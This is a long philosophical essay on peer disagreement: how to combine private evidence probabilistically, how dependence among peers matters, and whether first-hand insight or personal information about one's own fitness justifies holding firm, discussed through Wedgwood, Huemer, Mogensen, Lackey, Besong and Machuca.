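Private evidence need not be independent. Suppose Ruth and Sam trained under the same teacher and picked up from her the same feel for the subject, which favours p with a ratio of 2. Ruth also has an insight of her own that favours p with a ratio of 2, so her private evidence has a ratio of 4 in favour. Sam has an insight of his own with a ratio of 8 against p, so his private evidence has a ratio of 4 against. If the public evidence again puts p at 20 per cent, Ruth still announces 50 per cent and Sam 5.9 per cent, and their claims still look equal and opposite.

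But multiplying 4 by 1/4 counts the teacher's influence twice. Counting it once gives 2 × 2 × 1/8 = 1/2, so the correct odds are 1:8 and both of them should move to 11 per cent. Easwaran and colleagues handle such cases by asking what opinion the two people would hold on their common background alone. In Southern California, where 80 per cent of days are sunny, a friend who puts the chance of sun next Saturday at 80 per cent has told you nothing new. Ruth and Sam's common background, which includes the teacher's influence, puts them both at 33 per cent, so they can use Weatherson's formula with 33 in place of 20.

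Ruth and Sam can do this only if they know what they have in common. Weatherson remarks that outsiders to a field usually can't identify what its experts share, and people who can't put their insights into words may not be able to either. He offers an approximation for someone who can guess how much of the evidence is independent. When two people share all their evidence, the combined opinion is the geometric average of their opinions, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of their odds. When they share none, their odds are multiplied. In between, the combined opinion is a mix of these two results, weighted by how much of the evidence they share.

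A strong disagreement also limits how much evidence two people can share. In a second version of the marble game, Carmen replaces only some of the nine unmarked marbles before she shows Zack the jar. Each replacement can change the count of white marbles by at most one, so if Ivy reports 80 per cent and Zack 30, Carmen must have replaced at least five. But people can misjudge their evidence. Easwaran and colleagues describe two chicken sexers who look at the same chick, one 70 per cent confident that it is male and the other 90 per cent. Both have the same sensory information, but for all they know they are responding to different cues. If two sexers reached opposite verdicts because each had noticed something the other missed, there would be two pieces of evidence to combine. If they were responding to the same cue, at least one of them would have misread it, and their disagreement would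 be higher-order evidence of a mistake.

One person's evidence may also include all of the other's. In Weatherson's third game, one expert sees a jar of twenty marbles and the other sees ten of the same twenty, and Player doesn't know who saw more. Player should then move close to whichever expert's opinion is further from the starting point of 50 per cent, because a stronger opinion probably comes from more evidence. If the experts report 40 and 80 per cent, Player ends up at 80. If they report 30 and 70 per cent, the opinions are equally far from 50, and Player stays at 50.

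Ruth can infer the strength of Sam's insight only if she knows his starting opinion. Sam might have no insight and simply think that the public evidence supports 5.9 per cent. His report would then reflect no private evidence, although Ruth would have a new reason to ask whether she had read the public evidence correctly. According to Pettigrew and Weisberg, if you know the other person's starting opinion, you can divide it out of their current opinion to get the strength of their evidence. If you don't, multiplying the two current opinions has the same effect as first merging the two starting opinions and then updating on both people's evidence. They think this compromise can be welcome, because the other person's starting opinion may reflect tacit knowledge that you lack.

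### Several peers

If several people have independent insights of equal strength, only the difference between the numbers on each side matters. Three insights for p and two against have the same combined ratio as one insight for p and none against. If Ruth faces two people like Sam instead of one, her odds go from 1:1 to 1:16, and her credence should be 5.9 per cent. Two opposing claims can outweigh hers even with a one-sided discount. In the hollow-claim example, two claims with a ratio of 2.6 each combine to about 7 against her 4, which lowers her credence from 80 per cent to 37.

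Whether peers are independent matters more as their number grows. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, argues that when you could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts for only as much as the belief of one of them. For cases in between, Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if you think five partly dependent peers are worth three independent ones, you raise each one's odds to the power of 3/5. Suppose Ruth starts from the public 20 per cent and has an insight for p, while five people claim insights against it, each insight with a ratio of 4. She should end up at about 0.1 per cent if the five are independent, and at about 1.5 per cent if they are worth three. If she could have predicted their agreement with certainty, they count as one and cancel her insight, leaving her at 20 per cent. Someone who doesn't know how the five came by their insights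 cannot tell which figure is right.

The order in which Ruth meets her peers should not affect her final opinion, but it does if she averages her opinion with each of theirs in turn. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, a person at 30 per cent who meets a peer at 50 and then one at 80 ends up at 60 per cent, but at 52.5 if she meets them in the reverse order. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that multiplication is the only standard rule for which the order makes no difference, if a person's revised opinion will influence her opinions on other matters.

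By the rule about differences, 101 insights for p and 100 against should move Ruth as far as a single insight would, but so even a split is strong evidence that the insights are much weaker than they feel. If they were independent and right 80 per cent of the time, 201 people would divide at about 161 to 40. One more insight, including Ruth's own, is therefore almost no evidence about p. A single disagreement has a milder version of the same effect. Two people whose insights are each right 80 per cent of the time will disagree 32 per cent of the time, while two people flipping coins will disagree 50 per cent of the time, so Sam's disagreement gives Ruth a little more reason to suspect that both of them are guessing.

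### Balanced evidence can make an estimate firmer

After two insights cancel, Ruth may have the same estimate as before but a different probability distribution behind it. The clearest cases concern an unknown proportion, such as how often a bent coin lands heads. Suppose she starts with a uniform distribution, which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. Her estimate that the next flip will land heads is 50 per cent. If she then sees five heads and five tails, her distribution becomes Beta(6,6), where each 6 is the five results observed plus one for the uniform start. Her estimate is still 50 per cent, but the distribution now peaks in the middle, and its standard deviation has fallen from 29 percentage points to 14.

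She also changes her estimate less in response to new flips. If the next three flips all land heads, someone who began with the uniform distribution and had seen no other flips would raise the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, while someone starting from Beta(6,6) would raise it only to 60. Pettigrew and Weisberg use this equivalence to describe expertise. A person who has handled many similar coins may strongly suspect that this one is fair, and her opinion may match a beginner's after ten evenly split flips, although she has never seen this coin land.

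They also give a case in which private evidence clashes. Two friends start with uniform distributions, and each flips the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Averaging their distributions gives a curve with two humps, which makes it more likely that the coin is strongly biased one way or the other than that it is about fair. Multiplying the distributions gives the curve that either friend would have after seeing all 40 flips, a single hump centred on 50 per cent heads and narrower than either friend's own. Together they have learned a good deal about the coin, though their combined estimate is the same 50 per cent they both started with.

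Balanced evidence does not make an estimate firmer on every disputed question. Free will is either compatible with determinism or not, and there is no unknown frequency to estimate. If Ruth is at 50 per cent on such a question, a new, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 takes her to 80 per cent, whether she started with no evidence or with a large amount that cancels out. Her estimate becomes harder to move only if the conflicting insights also taught her something about how reliable insights are.

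### What repeated exchange reveals

People who keep talking can learn more about each other's private evidence than they would from one exchange of numbers. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two honest and ideally rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current opinions on a question are common knowledge, then those opinions are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both opinions, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis turned this into a procedure, which Aaronson describes in *The Complexity of Agreement*. The two people take turns announcing their current probability, each revising it after hearing the other's, and they eventually agree if there are finitely many possible states of the world. Aaronson shows that, however much each of them knows, they need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to come within a margin ε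 of each other with high probability. Nobody has to describe any evidence, so such people can reach agreement even if one of them has an insight that they can't put into words. If Ruth and Sam keep disagreeing after many rounds, then either they had different priors or at least one of them is not reasoning ideally or doubts that the other is reasoning ideally and honestly. Agreement does not guarantee that they have shared all their private evidence. If Ruth has seen how one fair coin landed and Sam has seen another, and the question is whether the two coins match, each will announce 50 per cent every time, although their evidence together would settle the question.

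## Does my own evidence count for more because I have it first-hand?

Ruth knows about Sam's insight only because he told her. She may believe every word and still not see what he sees. If Sam is honest and well calibrated, this makes no difference to the arithmetic of weighing the two insights. According to Premise 4 of the matching-claim objection, evidence of my peer's evidence likewise has the same weight as my own evidence. Several philosophers deny this premise. Without claiming that Ruth's insight is better than Sam's, they say that she may go on relying on hers because she has it, whereas she only knows about his.

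### Having an insight and hearing about one

In *Rational Disagreement Defended*, Earl Conee (2010) argues against the principle that peers who know they share every rational consideration bearing on a claim cannot be justified in taking different attitudes to it. His main reason is that the two may still rationally regard themselves as having different evidence. Suppose Ruth and Sam have gone through all the arguments and described their insights as well as they can. Ruth may reasonably think that her belief rests partly on seeing the point, and that Sam, who has only heard her describe her insight, lacks that part of the basis. Sam may reasonably think the same about his own insight. Conee holds that if both perspectives are rational, they can justify different attitudes.

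Private evidence explains how two people who have said everything they can might reasonably begin with different views, but it does not yet explain why either may keep their view. Two doctors who have each seen half of a patient's test results know that their evidence differs, but neither would treat that as a reason to rely on her own half. If Ruth thinks that Sam has evidence she lacks, she has a reason to wonder what she is missing.

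Ralph Wedgwood's *The Moral Evil Demons* (2010) offers a reason for keeping one's own view in a disagreement. It concerns moral intuitions, which are states in which a moral verdict strikes someone as true without explicit reasoning. If it strikes Ruth that breaking a certain promise would be wrong, she can believe that it would be wrong without first noticing that she has an intuition and working out that her intuitions are usually right. Sam's intuition, however, can affect her belief only through her belief that he has it. Wedgwood concludes that people may rely on their current intuitions without independent evidence that those intuitions are reliable, and that no rule could require them to trust other people's intuitions in the same way, because nobody is able to.

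Michael Bergmann makes a similar point about disagreement in general, that someone who hears a report of an insight gains only the belief that somebody has it.

The gap Wedgwood and Bergmann describe would remain even if people could communicate perfectly, and they can't. Most beliefs about hard questions depend on years of reading, conversation and experience, and nobody can lay all of that out for an opponent, because some of it is too long to recite and some has been forgotten. So two peers who disagree about such questions never have exactly the same evidence. Ernest Sosa discussed such cases in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2010), but he was careful about what a believer may conclude about an opponent. Biro and Lampert report his view that settling questions subject to persistent disagreement takes "ulterior reasons", although a bare disagreement may be enough to discredit somebody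 who denies that I have a headache.

### Two people who may both hold firm

Sam can use these replies as easily as Ruth can. He has his own insight and only a report of hers, and he can't lay out all of his evidence either. This symmetry would defeat a claim to have the better insight, because they can't both have the better one, but it doesn't defeat Ruth's claim to have her own insight first-hand, because Sam can have his first-hand too. So Ruth may believe p, Sam may deny it, and each may think the other is being reasonable, without the symmetry requiring either of them to give way.

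In *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms* (2011), Michael Huemer compares this position with familiar views in ethics. Most people think it is usually wrong to kill an innocent person even to stop two other people from each killing one, so they give more weight to their own killings than to anybody else's. Huemer calls a norm like this agent-centred, and asks whether there are agent-centred norms for belief. Under an agent-neutral norm, if having an intuition would justify me in believing p to some degree, then knowing for certain that somebody else has it justifies me to the same degree. Under an agent-centred norm, my own intuition sometimes counts for more, even when, as Huemer stipulates, I don't suspect the other person of lying and have no more reason to doubt their reliability than my own.

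He then gives the case against favouring oneself. An ethical egoist, who thinks that everybody should pursue their own interests, can deny that he is claiming to be special, as an egotist would. A believer who favours her own intuitions might say the same. But the egoist can add that things are good only for one person or another, so my happiness and yours give reasons to different people. The believer can't add this, because claims aren't true only for one person or another. If two people have many conflicting intuitions, at most one of them can be reliable, so someone who sides with her own intuitions against everybody else's is implying that hers are the most reliable in the world.

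That is a serious difficulty for anyone who holds firm as a policy. It is less serious for someone who does so once, since a person can be right about free will without being right about everything. Ruth could also say that she has drawn no conclusion about her reliability and has only believed what seemed true to her. But if she does this in every dispute with Sam, she will end up convinced that she has the better record, like Elga's copy-editor.

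Huemer nonetheless defends an agent-centred view, but only about the foundations of a person's beliefs. He thinks all of a person's justification ultimately comes from their own appearances. If something seems true to you and you have no specific grounds for doubt, you have some justification for believing it. You don't first need evidence that your appearances are reliable, because you could gather that evidence only through further appearances, which would need evidence of their own, and so on without end. Other people's appearances give you no reason to believe anything until you have some evidence that those people are reliable.

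Normal people have plenty of evidence that others are reliable. You know that when someone else seems to see a squirrel, there is almost always a squirrel, so you can believe in it without seeing it yourself. Huemer therefore thinks that in practice people should behave very much as the agent-neutral norm requires. Two people could in principle know all of each other's evidence, know that each was justified, and still disagree, if neither had any reason to think the other reliable. He allows that disputes over philosophical intuitions might sometimes be like this, but doubts that it happens often. He suspects that people usually have good reason to trust others and refuse because they are attached to their own opinions.

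So Huemer's foundations give Ruth a reason to hold firm against a stranger, but not against a peer like Sam, who has already earned her trust.

A rule that lets both sides hold firm also has a drawback. Catherine Elgin's *Persistent disagreement*, in the magazine *Seminar*, describes two peers, Jack and Jill, who follow Kelly's advice and stay resolute. Each thinks the other irrational, and neither can find out who is rational without first finding out who is right. Elgin thinks it is hard to be confident that a belief is well founded while conceding that a peer reasonably considers it irrational. Wedgwood's version avoids some of this difficulty, because Ruth and Sam needn't think each other irrational. But Elgin also objects that someone who can easily dismiss a peer's opinion has no reason to re-examine her own position or look for more evidence, and so loses a way of finding her mistakes.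 That objection applies to Wedgwood's version too.

### How much a report can carry

Sam's insight need not carry less weight for Ruth than her own, though Wedgwood is right that it reaches her less directly. Suppose a nurse reads a patient's blood pressure off a screen and calls it out to a doctor across the room. The doctor can't form her belief directly from the screen, and she needs a reason to rely on the nurse that she wouldn't need if she looked herself. But if she knows that the nurse reads screens as well as she does, she should give the number the same weight as if she had read it herself.

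Feldman made the same complaint about insights. In the passage that Biro and Lampert quote, he could see no basis for someone to justify a belief merely because the insight behind it "happens to occur inside of him". The fact that an insight occurred to me rather than to you is not further evidence about free will or God.

Sam might be lying or exaggerating, or Ruth might have misunderstood him, and she runs no such risk with her own insight. This is a real advantage of first-hand evidence, but it is small between honest people who talk at length. In the earlier example of claims that may be hollow, a one-in-twenty chance that Sam's claim is hollow would leave Ruth at 52 per cent instead of 50.

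The greater risk is that a feeling of insight is unrelated to the truth, and having the feeling first-hand doesn't protect Ruth from that. She knows for certain that p strikes her as true, but not whether the feeling is connected to the facts. Sam is no better placed to know this about his own feeling.

Someone who wants to hold firm can still ask how Sam earned Ruth's trust. On questions like ethics, where nobody can look up the answers, she probably counted him as reliable because he tended to agree with her. If trust depends on agreement, then a disagreement is a reason to lower it. Andreas Mogensen makes this point in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, although he is arguing for the other side. He adds that a disagreement may set a question apart from the others. Suppose two people agree about everything in ethics except one question, on which their intuitions flatly conflict.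 Sharing sound judgment on everything else did not lead them both to the right answer there, so a person's record on the rest of ethics may be no better than chance for telling who is right about the exception.

But if Sam's record on the rest of ethics doesn't show that he is reliable about this question, Ruth's record doesn't show that she is either. She then has no evidence of how well she judges it, so her only reason for favouring herself can be the default trust that Wedgwood and Huemer allow people to place in how things strike them. Whether she may hold firm depends on whether that default trust also covers how things strike other people.

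Mogensen thinks it does not, at least for moral intuitions. Under his principle of Parity of Trust, if I know that you have a certain moral intuition, I have the same initial justification for believing its content as I would if I had the intuition myself, other things being equal. Allan Gibbard and Richard Foley had already argued that people who trust themselves must trust others, but they relied on facts about human beings, for instance that we got our basic concepts from other people and that our minds work in similar ways. On their argument, a disagreement can weaken the case for trust because it is evidence that our minds are less similar. Mogensen instead argues that nothing about being me could make my intuitions deserve a default trust that yours do not. He concludes that people should usually suspend judgment when their moral intuitions conflict and neither has anything more to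 say. He confines the argument to morality and leaves open whether it applies to other subjects.

### Disagreeing with an earlier self

Mogensen's best argument against Wedgwood is about a person who disagrees with himself. A philosopher considers Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and you can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards them. The diverted trolley will stop only because it hits one person standing on the loop. He reads the description carefully, and it strikes him that you may divert the trolley. After a cigarette break, he rereads it with equal care, and now it strikes him that you may not, though he remembers the earlier intuition.

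The philosopher has the second intuition but only knows that he had the first. If having an intuition gives it a weight that merely knowing about it does not, he may side with the second, unless he has independent evidence that his earlier intuitions are reliable. Mogensen finds this plainly wrong. The philosopher has no reason to think he judged better after the cigarette than before it, so he should suspend judgment.

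A defender of Wedgwood might say that the man's change of mind shows that his intuitions are unreliable, since at most one of two contradictory verdicts can be correct. Mogensen replies that the same is true when two people have contradictory intuitions, so anyone who says this has accepted that disagreement between people undermines both their beliefs. The defender could answer that the man's two intuitions came from a single faculty, which has turned out to be unreliable. But then the man should doubt all his intuitions about trolleys, and he seems to have a reason to doubt only the one that changed.

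The defender might say instead that the man does have independent evidence about his earlier self. Mogensen thinks our verdict on the case doesn't depend on that detail. It is hard to be sure, because everybody has some evidence of how well they were thinking ten minutes ago, and it is difficult to imagine it away. The case may therefore fail to prove that an intuition deserves trust when nothing is known about its owner. But it does support a claim that matters more for peers, which is that when the man has reason to think two intuitions are equally reliable, having one of them now is no reason to favour it. Ruth has the same kind of reason to think Sam's insight is as reliable as hers.

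Wedgwood anticipates cases like this and offers his own, in which he learns that he will one day find it admirable for the police to torture suspects. He thinks it would be rational to conclude that his moral sense will deteriorate, and that he may rely on his present intuitions in reaching that conclusion. This is convincing, but Mogensen explains it without giving present intuitions any special weight. Either Wedgwood's present self or his future self is badly mistaken. He knows a great deal about his present self and almost nothing about what will happen to him before he comes to admire torture, so he can reasonably suspect that something will damage his judgment. The philosopher with the cigarette, by contrast, knows everything relevant about the intervening ten minutes, and none of it favours either verdict. The torture example is also a poor test of how much weight a bare intuition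 deserves, since most of what Wedgwood believes about cruelty supports his present view.

The comparison with an earlier self also applies to forgotten evidence. Someone who remembers only the conclusion of her reading no longer has the evidence first-hand, but something like a report from her earlier self. If the evidence she can never share with her peer is of this kind, she can't claim the advantage that Wedgwood describes, because she has only a verdict without its grounds, and she has her peer's verdict in much the same form. Machuca points out that people usually explain their changes of mind as improvements. In doing so, they concede that they were capable of being wrong about a controversial question, which gives them a reason to ask why they couldn't be wrong again.

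Ruth's defender could stop giving present intuitions special standing and claim that she owes default trust to all her own intuitions, past, present and future, but not to Sam's. The man with the cigarette would then have to suspend judgment, and Ruth would not. Mogensen tests this position with a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. I am fatally injured, and surgeons will transplant half of my brain into another body. The survivor will have my memories and character, and I know he will find it intuitive that you may divert the trolley in the Loop Case. The surgeons may also transplant the other half into a second body. If they do, there will be two survivors with an equal claim to be me, and since they are two different people, neither of them is me. So if I owe default trust only to my own intuitions, learning that the second operation will succeed removes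 my reason to believe that you may divert the trolley. That is bizarre, because an operation on the other half of my brain has no bearing on whether you may divert the trolley.

The defender could say that what matters is psychological continuity, the chains of memory and other causal links that connect me with each survivor whether there is one of them or two. Mogensen replies that such links also connect different people, because believing what somebody tells you puts one of their beliefs into your mind. A listener who believed a stranger for no good reason would thereby become slightly continuous with the stranger and gain a slight reason to believe whatever the stranger said next, but believing someone without good reason doesn't make it reasonable to keep believing them. These arguments are a problem for the view that intuitions deserve trust because of whose they are. Wedgwood doesn't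 hold that view, since he would let you rely directly on another person's intuition if you somehow could, so the case of the cigarette remains the main argument against him.

### Judging from where one stands

Enoch's case for trusting a peer less when the peer denies p begins with the fact that nobody can form a belief, including one about how reliable someone else is, without relying on how things seem to them. As Justin Lee explains in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, Enoch infers that much of my evidence about a peer is the peer's track record as I see it. When I think the peer got something right, I gain evidence that he is as reliable as I am, and when I think he got something wrong, I gain evidence that he is less reliable. Machuca replies that taking up the first-person standpoint rarely breaks the tie, because the peer and I still look symmetrical from within it.

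Lee agrees with Machuca's conclusion and adds another reason for it. In his example, he thinks a café's mousse contains Guanaja chocolate, and his friend Solomon thinks it contains Caraïbe. Enoch could say that an onlooker who hasn't tasted the mousse should give the two men's opinions equal weight, but that Lee has tasted it and should go by what he tasted. Lee replies that he also knows, from his own point of view, that he makes mistakes about chocolate. His past conversations with Solomon suggest that they make them equally often, so Solomon is no more likely than Lee to be wrong this time. Enoch's rule would apply only to someone who didn't realise that he was fallible or that his friend thought him wrong, and Lee considers such people very rare.

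Even if Enoch is right that Lee should trust Solomon less, the reduction can be too small to entitle Lee to keep a confident belief. Suppose the two have tasted a hundred chocolates and checked the wrapper each time, and each was right ninety times. Lee now counts the mousse as a success for himself and a failure for Solomon, which makes the scores 91 and 90 out of 101. If their errors are independent and one of the two must be right about the mousse, Lee is about 53 per cent likely to be right.

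Enoch's argument has more force when there is no independent way to check who is right, because then I may have little to go on besides how often I think my peer has been right. Philosophers are usually in that position. But I would have to judge my own record in the same way, and anyone who judges their present opinions by those same opinions will find them all correct.

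## Does knowing my own state of mind break the tie?

A person who wants to trust herself over a peer needs a reason that doesn't rest on the disputed opinion. Personal information seems to provide one, because she can know that she is sober without first deciding who is right. Lackey (2010) made personal information a central part of a theory of disagreement in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*.

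On her theory, how far a disagreement should move me depends on how justifiably confident I was beforehand and whether I know things about my own condition that I don't know about the other person's. For example, I may know that I am not depressed, exhausted or suffering side effects from a prescribed medicine. If my belief was already very well justified and I have this personal information, I may conclude that something is wrong with the other person, stop treating them as a peer on this question and keep my belief unchanged. If my belief was only weakly justified, I should revise it substantially, even if I felt sure of it.

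Besong remarks that Lackey doesn't explain why prior confidence should matter so much. A natural explanation starts from the different ways people go wrong. Healthy, sober people make ordinary slips, such as forgetting to carry a digit. People also make mistakes because they are drunk, ill or confused, and sometimes they give a wrong answer as a joke. Personal information helps me rule out drink, illness and jokes in my own case, but not ordinary slips.

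Suppose that people make ordinary slips 500 times in 10,000 when they add up a restaurant bill in their heads, but only once in 10,000 when they say which street a favourite restaurant is on. Suppose also that on either question people answer wrongly another 10 times in 10,000 because they are drunk, ill, confused or joking, and that checking my own condition cuts this figure to 1 for me. On the restaurant's street, my neighbour's chance of error is then 11 in 10,000 and mine is 2, so if we disagree, I am about 85 per cent likely to be right. On the bill, the chances are 510 and 501, so my self-knowledge barely helps.

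| What I know about our conditions | Chance that I am right about the bill | Chance that I am right about the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either of us | 50% | 50% |
| I have checked myself and know nothing about him | 50.5% | 85% |
| I have checked myself, and he is half as likely as usual to be unfit | 50.2% | 75% |
| We have both checked ourselves equally well | 50% | 50% |

My personal information is the same in both disputes, and Lackey herself says that nearly all ordinary disagreements involve some asymmetry of this kind. Personal information can matter only when ordinary slips are rare, so prior confidence explains why the two disputes have different outcomes.

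Conciliationists can accept this calculation because it respects Independence. It uses estimates of how often people like us go wrong on questions like this one, without assuming that the restaurant is on the street where I think it is. It also supports less confidence than Lackey allows, since 85 per cent is far below the near-certainty I started with. To remain 99 per cent sure, I would have to think my neighbour 99 times as likely as me to have gone wrong.

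### A restaurant, a lunch guest and a headache

In Lackey's restaurant case, I have lived in Chicago for fifteen years, and My Thai is one of my favourite restaurants. My neighbour Jack moved into the building the same weekend I did and knows the city as well as I do. I tell him I am going to My Thai on Michigan Avenue, and he says it is on State Street. Lackey thinks I can remain just as confident about where it is, since I have eaten there many times, have not been drinking or taking drugs, and have ample evidence that my memory works.

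Jack can say all of this too. He has lived in the city just as long, and I know he has eaten at My Thai because I sometimes bump into him there. When he first contradicts me, I still have an advantage, because I know that I am well and can only presume that he is. I lose that advantage as he answers my questions. If he turns out to be sober, serious and puzzled by my answer, I have no more reason to suspect his memory than he has to suspect mine, and one of us should look up the address.

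The advantage is larger when two roommates disagree about whether a friend is having lunch at their table. I see the friend and my roommate doesn't. I know that I have never hallucinated, that I have had no alcohol or drugs, and that my contact lenses are in. Sober people with good eyesight are hardly ever wrong about whether somebody is sitting opposite them at lunch, so something strange must have happened to one of us.

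The most likely explanation is probably that my roommate is joking. If he makes such a joke at one lunch in a thousand, and I hallucinate a whole person at one lunch in a million, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in my favour and I can reasonably ignore him. My best evidence is that I know I am being serious. If he becomes frightened and insists that he means it, that evidence no longer helps me much, and the question becomes which of us is hallucinating or failing to see. He can also say that he has never hallucinated and has taken no drugs. Machuca asks how either of us could know that we have never hallucinated, since nobody has checked everything they have seen and heard against a recording or another witness.

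In Sosa's headache case, a boss thinks an employee is faking. The dispute is over whether she is in pain, and she feels the pain, so she isn't relying on being a careful judge. The boss can't make a matching claim. Even if he is sober, rested and sincere, he has no access to what she feels.

Sosa uses this case to argue against Independence. He says the employee may dismiss her boss's opinion because she does have a headache, which is what the boss denies. She is plainly entitled to dismiss it, but conciliationists can explain why without giving up Independence. Before the dispute, nobody would have thought the boss as likely as the employee to be right about her headaches, so he was never her peer on this question.

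### Besong's counterexamples

Besong uses "conviction" for a belief that was very well justified before the dispute. He takes Lackey to be committed to a principle he names Immunity, which says that a disagreement cannot undermine my conviction as long as I know more about my own mental fitness than about my opponent's. Since I nearly always do, nearly all my convictions would be safe from disagreement with nearly anyone. Besong allows that Lackey may hold something weaker, but she does write that high justification together with personal information "is sufficient for breaking the prior epistemic symmetry".

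His first counterexample adapts a well-known story by Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson. Keith sees a man steal a library book by hiding it under his coat. He is sure that the man is Tom Grabit, who has attended his classes, and when he calls out Tom's name the thief runs away. His colleague Terence, who also teaches Tom, disagrees. Tom told Terence that he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and Terence has heard that Tom has an identical twin, John, who may have been in the library. Keith should obviously become less sure. But his belief was a conviction and he knows more about his own fitness than about Terence's, so Immunity permits him to stay just as sure.

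A defender of Lackey could say that Terence has better evidence than Keith and so is no longer his peer. Besong thinks their evidence is about equally good. Terence's story would explain why Keith thought he saw Tom, but Keith's evidence could explain Terence's story too, since Tom might have invented the conference and the twin to cover up the theft.

Or the defender could say that the theory covers only the bare fact that a peer disagrees, and that Terence has undermined Keith's belief by giving him new information about Tom. Besong replies that Lackey explicitly means to cover ordinary disputes, in which the two sides know different things. He argues that it would be arbitrary to count differences in sobriety but ignore differences in what people know about the case.

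The defender's reply is better than Besong allows. Keith could first take account of Terence's news, find that he is no longer so well justified, and only then apply Lackey's theory. Besong needs a case in which Immunity prevents the news from having its proper effect, and he gets one by continuing one of Lackey's stories.

In Lackey's story, I am in a library with my friend Eva when something flies past the window, and I say that I enjoyed seeing the magpie. Eva was looking out of the window too, and she says that nothing flew by. Lackey thinks I can't be very confident that it was a magpie, or even a bird, since I only glimpsed it. But I can be very confident that something flew past, and I may infer that something is the matter with Eva.

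In Besong's continuation, Bird II, Eva isn't surprised by what I say. She explains that engineering students have been testing holograms all over campus, including one of a bird, and that the holograms are visible only from certain angles. Last week she saw a dog among the bookcases, but a friend couldn't see it. It would be dogmatic of me to remain certain that something really flew past. But if I have already decided that something is wrong with Eva, I also have a reason to distrust what she says about the holograms. I would then keep my conviction by discounting the person who could correct it.

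The twin and hologram cases show where Immunity goes wrong. Lackey's inference works when it is hard to see how two healthy, honest people could disagree, so one of them is probably unhealthy or dishonest. Terence and Eva each provide a way that two healthy, honest people could disagree. Keith's sobriety doesn't help him tell identical twins apart, and my good eyesight doesn't help me tell a good hologram from a bird. Once I know about the holograms, I have much less reason to think anything is wrong with Eva, and therefore much less reason to distrust her.

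Besong tries to repair the principle with Immunity\*, which adds the condition that my opponent's evidence would not undermine my belief even if it were true. This gives the right answers about Tom Grabit and the hologram. He then tests it on a case called Careful Checking. You and Joe often have lunch together, split the bill and add a 20 per cent tip. This time you work out in your head that you each owe $12, and Joe gets $15. You each check with a calculator, and you get $12 again while Joe gets $15 again. Most philosophers, including Lackey, think that you may now stick to $12. But Joe's evidence is that he did the sum correctly on a calculator. If that were true, your answer would be wrong, so Immunity\* does not protect it, and Besong concludes that you would have to suspend judgment.

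Besong concludes that we weigh an opponent's evidence by how much we trust the person who offers it, rather than treating it as established fact. Immunity lets us lower that trust too easily, and Immunity\* never lets us lower it.

Comparing slips with unfitness explains the usual verdict on Careful Checking. Calculators remove nearly all ordinary slips, so if you and Joe still disagree, he may well be joking, cheating or badly confused, and you know that you are not joking or cheating. You have only Joe's word that he checked the sum, and you know nothing about his condition. If you watched him enter the right numbers on his own calculator and saw $15 appear, you would have to wonder whether your own calculator was faulty or you had misread the bill.

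### A weaker view without a principle

Besong also considers a weaker principle, Potential Immunity. Under it, my conviction is safe when I know more about my own fitness than about my opponent's and the most rational response in the circumstances is to think my opponent mistaken. So personal information breaks some ties but not others. He attributes a view of this kind to Michael Bergmann, who holds that a disagreement undermines my belief if and only if, on recognising it, I either do or should seriously question whether I am more trustworthy than the other person on this occasion.

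This view can agree with everybody's verdict on the twin, the hologram and the restaurant, but it does so by leaving open the key question of when I should doubt that I am the more trustworthy one. Bergmann says there are few uncontroversial answers and prefers to judge case by case. Besong objects that without a principle the view can't explain the verdicts on easy cases, or help with cases where people's intuitions are unclear or conflict.

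Besong considers several ways of filling the gap. One is that I may think my opponent mistaken if it still seems to me that he is after I have heard everything. But it still seems to Keith that he saw Tom, and it usually seems to dogmatic people that their opponents are mistaken. Besong agrees with Lackey that any subjective test like this would permit bias.

Another proposal is that I may think my opponent mistaken if he isn't very confident, or if I am justified in believing that he has no right to be as confident as I am. Besong finds this more promising, but the result depends on how I may justify that belief. If I may use the reasoning that led to my original view, I can always demote him, and the proposal becomes Immunity again. If I need independent reasons, as Independence requires, I may no longer be able to hold firm in the cases that made Lackey's theory attractive.

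Careful Checking suggests that these cases can be compatible with Independence. My independent reason is that ordinary slips are very unlikely for both of us, and I have ruled out most other sources of error in myself but not in Joe. This also gives Bergmann's view something like the missing principle, which is that I should think my opponent mistaken to the extent that he remains more exposed than I am to the sources of error on this sort of question. Keith's personal information doesn't help him in the library, because he is no less likely than anyone else there to be fooled by the twin.

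Besong anticipates that someone might use probabilities to fill the gap, and replies that this would require the same judgments Bergmann leaves out. He is right that the probabilities need a basis. People have a fair idea of how often they get restaurant bills and street names wrong, because they can usually find out afterwards, but nobody has such a figure for insights about free will.

### Machuca's doubts about self-knowledge

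In *Personal Information as Symmetry Breaker in Disagreements*, Machuca objects to using personal information to break the tie, and he expands on his objections in his book. One objection applies his argument about shared strategies. My opponent can also appeal to his clear head, and at most one of us is right. Machuca adds that people with delusions or false memories don't notice anything wrong, so if my roommate may be hallucinating without knowing it, I may be too.

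In the calculation above, I assumed that checking my condition cut my chance of being unfit from 10 in 10,000 to 1. That is reasonable for drunkenness and tiredness, which people can often detect in themselves (though less well as the condition gets more severe), but not for a drug with no noticeable signs, like the one in Lackey's story about the roommate. If all the remaining dangers are of that kind, my check doesn't lower my chance of being unfit, so the figures return to 11 against 11 and we are tied again. The value of my check therefore depends on whether I would have noticed being unfit.

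Machuca also doubts that we know our own minds well, even when nothing is wrong with us. He relies on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that people are often mistaken or confused about their own experience. For example, they don't know whether they dream in colour or in black and white, and they judge their own emotions and mental images badly. This argument is meant to threaten even the headache case, but it doesn't, because somebody can be unsure how blurred the edges of her visual field are and still have no doubt that her head hurts. Schwitzgebel's examples do give us a reason to distrust fine judgments about our own inner states, and the feeling that one has an insight may be closer to these cases than to a headache.

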